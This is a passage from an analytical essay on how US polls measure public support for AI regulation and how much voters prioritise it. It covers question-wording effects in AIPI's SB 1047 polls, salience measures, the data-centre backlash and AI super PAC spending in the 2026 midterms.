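Other answers in the same survey suggest this support was weakly held. When AIPI asked whether state legislators should vote for the bill, 47% said yes, 15% said no and 38% weren't sure. About a third were unsure whether the governor should sign it. Two questions later, AIPI asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough. The published results show no "not sure" answer, and 60% said "just right", presumably including some who had been unsure on the earlier questions.

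The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) found 65% support in early August and 70% later that month. The later August question opened with the same words as July's, so wording can't fully explain the differences between polls. News coverage may have increased support, or AIPI may have reached a different mix of volunteers. In AIPI's *Poll*, the institute's director, Daniel Colson, called the 65% result part of an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill without the changes that AI companies wanted. He overstated the case, because so many people had been unsure in July.

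| Poll, 2024 | Arguments in the main question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters (David Binder Research), May | None against | 77% | Not reported |
| AIPI, July | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, early August | Not given in the release | 65% | 25% |
| Chamber of Commerce (Rosenblatt), August | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, late August | Both sides | 70% | Not reported |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

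The September poll is the most valuable of the six because Ball, a sceptic of regulation, helped to write it. The question mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It also included the argument, made by many opponents, that the bill would concentrate power in a few companies by harming open-source AI (models that others can freely use and modify). Support was still 62%, within the range of the polls AIPI had written alone.

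The supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 26 and then to 15 as the survey went on. The AI Policy Institute reports that in the second version, which asked voters which side's arguments they agreed with more, supporters led by 54% to 28%. The opponents' case now included the view that the state should deal with current harms and leave long-term risks to the federal government. The third version named people and organisations on each side, and supporters led by 48% to 33%.

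The names seem to have mattered most to Democrats. Between the second and third versions, the share of Democrats siding with the bill's supporters fell from 61% to 50%, probably because the third version listed Nancy Pelosi among the opponents and Elon Musk among the supporters. The share of Republicans barely changed (46% and 47%). A real campaign would look more like the third version than the first, and in the third version the bill's supporters were ahead but short of a majority.

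AIPI's announcement contains no comment from Ball, and he does not appear to have published his own interpretation of the results. He could have accepted all three and still opposed the bill, as Governor Gavin Newsom did when he vetoed it that month.

### What "no regulation" meant

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) deliberately varied the wording of its poll for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), asking 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% for government testing of models for national security risks to 78% for mandatory guardrails when the alternative was "no regulation".

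The 78% depends on an odd alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) describes "no regulation" as meaning that "all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users" and that developers face no additional rules. But existing law doesn't put all the responsibility on users. People can sue companies over harmful products, and consumer protection and discrimination laws have no general exemption for AI, although courts are still working out how some of these rules apply to it. The option sounds more like legal immunity for developers than like the status quo, so it isn't surprising that only 8% picked it.

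AIPI says it paired each option with its strongest objection, but this question includes no objection to guardrails and lists preventing bioweapons as one of their purposes. If respondents saw the questions in the printed order, they had just said whether they agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI.

Milder alternatives did better but still lost. "Light-touch oversight", in which companies mostly test their own models and the government steps in after problems occur, got 20% against 68% for a formal safety review. Company-led standards got 24% against 62% for government-led ones. When AIPI described a single proposal with arguments on both sides, opposition ranged from 13% to 23%. Describing the deregulatory side more fairly may therefore double or triple its support but still leave it far behind.

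The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) got almost the same result from the guardrails question in January, when its *New Polling* reported 81% to 6% in states with competitive Senate races and 81% to 8% in competitive House districts. In 2023, YouGov repeated some of AIPI's questions word for word and got similar answers. YouGov's results suggest that AIPI's samples were sound, but repeating a question can't show that its wording was fair.

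Support for bans shifted much more. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep new data centres out of their community. That fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres with guardrails (which in this question included help for displaced workers). A temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems had 63% support when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% when it was guardrails. Publishing only the first result of each pair would have suggested majority support for bans. AIPI published both, and it interprets the 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for a ban.

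### Pollsters with no stake in AI safety

All eight of those questions came from one advocacy group, but other pollsters have also found majority support for regulation. For *Industry Regulation* (2026), YouGov asked adults whether various industries should be more or less regulated, without showing them any arguments. For AI, 59% said much more and 20% somewhat more, while 8% wanted no change and 5% wanted less regulation. Public Citizen, an advocacy group citing other pollsters, lists a 2024 YouGov result of 72% for more regulation and a 2025 Noble Predictive Insights result of 64% for government regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's figures of 65% and 68% are similar.

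People told YouGov they wanted more regulation of almost everything it asked about, including health insurance (65%) and utilities (54%), so part of the majority on AI may come from a general habit of asking for more rules. AI still had the largest share saying "much more", and the total share wanting more regulation was ten points higher for AI than for social media.

Earlier polls varied widely even without a campaign behind them. In January 2023 Monmouth University found 55% in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 41% against. In April Rethink Priorities (2023) used very similar wording and found 70% in favour and 21% against. Rethink Priorities has ties to effective altruism, so it isn't entirely disinterested, but it also tested a more neutral question about pausing some AI research and found 51% support, compared with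 58% to 61% for YouGov's versions.

The same two pollsters got opposite answers about AI itself. Monmouth found that 9% expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected more harm than good. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and offered fewer answer options. Wording can reverse the public's apparent view of AI, and AIPI's own results show that it can also determine whether a majority supports a ban.

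The wording of the polls has not reversed support for some kind of regulation. Of these polls, only the Chamber's found more people against a regulatory proposal than for it. That poll described the bill in a one-sided and inaccurate way, and even then less than half of respondents opposed it. Legislators can't use the headline figures to choose a method of regulation. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 74% of Californians backed "safety measures" for advanced AI, but only 53% backed the new state office that would have overseen them, and a third weren't sure.

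## Does low priority among voters mean there is no mandate?

Marc Andreessen's objection that Americans rank AI only 29th among political issues applies even to well-worded polls. People can agree with a pollster without giving anything up, but in an election they choose between candidates who also differ on prices, health care and immigration, so a legislator who ignores their wishes on AI may never lose votes over it.

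Critics can point to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered voters around the start of June. In that poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. It's hard to believe that people who literally expected extinction would rank two other issues higher, though some may doubt that any politician could prevent it.

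Congressional staff didn't expect AI to decide many votes either. For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior staffers picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms. 93% picked inflation and 6% picked AI or data centres.

### Rating, ranking and open questions

Pollsters measure salience in three main ways, and the results can look contradictory. One is a rating question, which asks how important or urgent an issue is. Respondents can call every issue important, and many do. Before the 2018 midterms, Gallup (2018) found that majorities of registered voters called 11 of 12 issues extremely or very important to their vote.

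A ranking question makes people choose one issue, or a few, from a list. An issue they care about a good deal can still score badly because they care more about something else. The results also depend on how the pollster divides up the list. Someone who fears losing her job to AI may choose "jobs", and someone who blames data centres for his electricity bill may choose "cost of living".

An open question offers no list of answers, so people name whatever comes to mind. In a 1987 study, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked Americans an open question about the country's most important problem, and about 2% named one of four fairly obscure issues, such as the quality of public schools. When they listed those four and invited people to name something else if they preferred, 60% chose one of the four.

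Voters can rate an issue as important without ranking it first, as the 2026 exit polls show. *How ICE quietly escaped the midterms heat* (Rahman, 2026) reports that 14% of voters named immigration as the country's most important issue, while 72% called immigration enforcement a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

Although a ranking is the better guide to what voters want Congress to do first, it doesn't reliably show whether they would mind being ignored on everything else. In Rasmussen Reports' *It's Still 'the Economy, Stupid'* (2026), 48% of likely voters said the economy would matter most to their vote and 3% said taxes. Few legislators would conclude that voters wouldn't mind a tax increase.

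### How AI's priority has changed

Axios' *AI regulation is not a priority for Americans* (2023) reported that regulating AI ranked 11th of 15 priorities. Of the respondents, 27% called it a top priority and another 33% important but a lower priority. Axios thought this lack of urgency might lead Congress to put off decisions until after the 2024 election, and Congress passed no broad AI law before the election.

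By May 2026, voters seemed to consider AI regulation pressing, at least when pollsters asked about it directly. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% said it was very urgent. The Argument found its 6% only two weeks later, also among registered voters. Opinion can't have collapsed that quickly, so the difference must come mainly from the questions.

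*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the best evidence of a trend because Navigator Research, the Democratic-aligned polling project behind it, has repeatedly asked people to choose five issues for the president and Congress to focus on.

| Date | Source | Question | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Axios | Is regulating AI a top priority? | 27% |
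| December 2025 | Navigator Research | Choose five issues | 7% |
| May 2026 | Balara | How urgent is federal action on AI regulation? | 77% extremely or very |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | Choose two issues | 6% |
| August 2026 | Navigator Research | Choose five issues | 11% |
| September 2026 | Navigator Research | Choose five issues | 16% |
| October 2026 | Navigator Research | Choose five issues | 21% |

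AI's share tripled in ten months, the largest rise for any issue Navigator tested in 2026. It matched crime and taxes, which seems inconsistent with the 29th place Andreessen cited for AI, though he may have been using an older ranking. AI was still far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

Over the same ten months, the share wanting more regulation rose by only six points, to 66%. Most people who want AI rules already wanted them in 2025. The share who thought politicians should make AI a priority changed more.

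### Whether political messages mobilise people

Politicians might try to raise AI's priority by talking about it more. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested such messages on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Each participant was randomly assigned to read one of three invented political statements about AI and automation, or none. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign any of three matching petitions on Change.org.

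Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. In the group that read nothing, 45% were willing to sign a petition, but this share was about three points lower among people who read the optimistic or balanced statement. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilisation, which they think helps explain why politicians have hesitated to campaign on it.

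The three-point figure does not fully support that conclusion, because it leaves out the pessimistic statement, which most resembles a campaign for regulation. The participants also read only one short text from a fictitious politician, whereas a real campaign repeats its message for months, often with local examples. They read it before the backlash against data centres began.

The experiment's clearest support for the critics is how few participants signed a petition. Almost 43% said they intended to, but only about 3% did. Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3% of the American population would still be 6.8 million signatures. That estimate is probably too high, since the participants had just spent several minutes thinking about AI and had a link in front of them.

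### How quickly priority can rise

Supporters of regulation reply that an issue can move up the rankings once people feel its effects. Data centres are their best example. In March 2025, voters supported building more of them nationwide by 65% to 14%, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). By April 2026, voters opposed them by 53% to 36%.

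Opposition to data centers kept growing during 2026. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that it rose from 49% in an Annenberg poll earlier in the year to 61% by the summer. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that seven in ten people opposed AI data centers in their own area, including 48% who were strongly opposed.

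Jobs could follow the same path. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI to abortion, on which polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would suffer in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI matter as much to voters.

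An issue can also lose priority quickly. Gallup (2022) found that 55% of voters rated gun policy extremely important shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, but four months later the figure had fallen by 17 points. Congress had passed a gun law in the meantime, so some voters may have thought it had dealt with the problem. A legislator who waits for AI to become voters' top priority may have only a few months to write a law, probably during an emergency.

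### The November 2026 midterms

Both sides can cite evidence from the midterms. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that, just before election day, sceptics cited an NBC News poll in which only 3% of voters called AI data centres the country's most important issue. Voters in ten states then decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. The side that wanted restrictions won all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), or all but two, according to Reason.

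The ballot measures are the strongest reply to the charge that people give up nothing by agreeing with a poll question. Voters who turn away a data centre may lose jobs, investment and property tax revenue for their town. The Ohio towns of Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua still approved outright bans.

It's much harder to show that data centres decided contests between candidates. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters. But voters were rating the issue rather than ranking it, and the immigration figures show that they can call an issue a major factor without putting it first. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, but still voted mostly for Republicans.

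In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centres a central part of his Senate campaign and won. Democrats who took a hard line on them also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Democrats did well almost everywhere in 2026, and Reason reports that those who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centres too, so that the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to campaign on the issue. If Reason is right, voters got what they wanted from both parties, which would make the issue look unimportant in the results.

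Some people who doubt that AI wins elections are giving campaign advice, not arguing against regulation. The commentator Matthew Yglesias has long urged Democrats to campaign on popular positions on issues voters already care about. In July 2026 that meant prices and affordability, the subject most voters wanted candidates to discuss, according to a Pew survey reported in *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms* (Butler, 2026). Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, has warned safety advocates against trying to build a mass movement, partly because they might not control its demands.

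The data centre backlash lends some support to Leicht's warning, because it has little to do with the safety of AI models. Trapnell says voters worry about water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on local utilities. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) found that support depended most on whether people thought a data centre would make their community a better place to live. Change Research found 55% opposition when its question mentioned AI and 51% when it did not. Most of these opponents would presumably also object to a very large warehouse that used as much power and water.

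### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and their investors acted as though elections mattered to AI policy. They spent through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The total was $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, received $25 million each from Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

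Their largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina's Senate race, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost.

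Both results are weak evidence of how voters regard AI regulation. New York Democrats had two candidates who favoured it, and most Republicans whom either AI network supported lost, which suggests a bad year for Republicans. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of twelve competitive races, but most of the money in those races came from crypto.

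The groups' choice of races is more informative. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told him that the groups had realised how far the public had soured on AI. White describes a less flattering motive: giving money to near-certain winners buys goodwill and improves a group's success rate. Both explanations could be true.

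### Whether low priority favours deregulation

If low priority means that voters have given no mandate for AI rules, it also means they have given none for removing them. In an Institute for Family Studies poll, 18% favoured the 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI, 55% opposed it and 27% were unsure. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from the budget bill.

A free-market critic can answer that doing nothing needs no mandate, so the burden falls on whoever proposes a new law. That position is consistent, but it doesn't help the case for preemption, which is itself a new federal law that many opponents of AI rules want Congress to pass.

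The aims that accelerationists stress also get less support when pollsters ask about them in the same way. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI. Only about half called promoting technological innovation extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China. Rating questions make every issue look more important, including innovation and competition with China.

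*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, argues that business usually wins on issues few voters follow, because politicians then rely on the groups that know the subject and stay involved. In AI policy, organised groups on both sides spend money, and in the Bores race the side that wanted more regulation spent more. But if Culpepper is right, a legislator who disregards public opinion because voters aren't watching will probably listen to lobbyists instead.

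Legislators also have a selfish reason to pay attention. V. O. Key, another political scientist, pointed out in 1961 that politicians worry about latent opinion, meaning what voters would think if an opponent or a disaster brought an issue to their attention. A legislator who voted to block state AI laws in a quiet year might have to defend that vote after an accident.

### A mandate to act and a mandate for a particular law

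The polls give reasonable support for a modest mandate to act, in that voters want Congress to take up AI regulation and few would object. Navigator Research found that only 12% wanted less regulation, while majorities of both parties wanted more. Even among frequent AI users, 62% wanted more. The mandate to act on prices is stronger, and a Congress with time for only one would have good grounds for choosing prices.

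The polls give much less support for any particular law. People disagree about who should regulate AI, and their answers again depend on how pollsters ask. In the survey behind MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026), 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. When Navigator let people choose the three bodies they trusted most to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside government and the industry, and 33% chose a new federal agency. In the Fox News poll, 54% of voters gave a great deal of responsibility to the tech industry, 51% to the federal government, and 39% to the states.

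Policy preferences also seem easy to shift. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, all three statements slightly raised support for stricter rules on large technology companies, including the one that praised AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, support for federal oversight varied by almost twenty points depending on the proposal and the alternative offered.

To claim a mandate for a particular law, a legislator would need polls that describe the law accurately, state its costs, offer realistic alternatives and ask whether people would turn against their representative over a vote on it. Most AI polls do one or two of these things. Local ballot measures come closer than the polls. Voters in the Ohio cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury voted to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power. Councils there can fairly claim a mandate to enforce that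 limit, but members of Congress can't cite those votes as a mandate for testing AI models.
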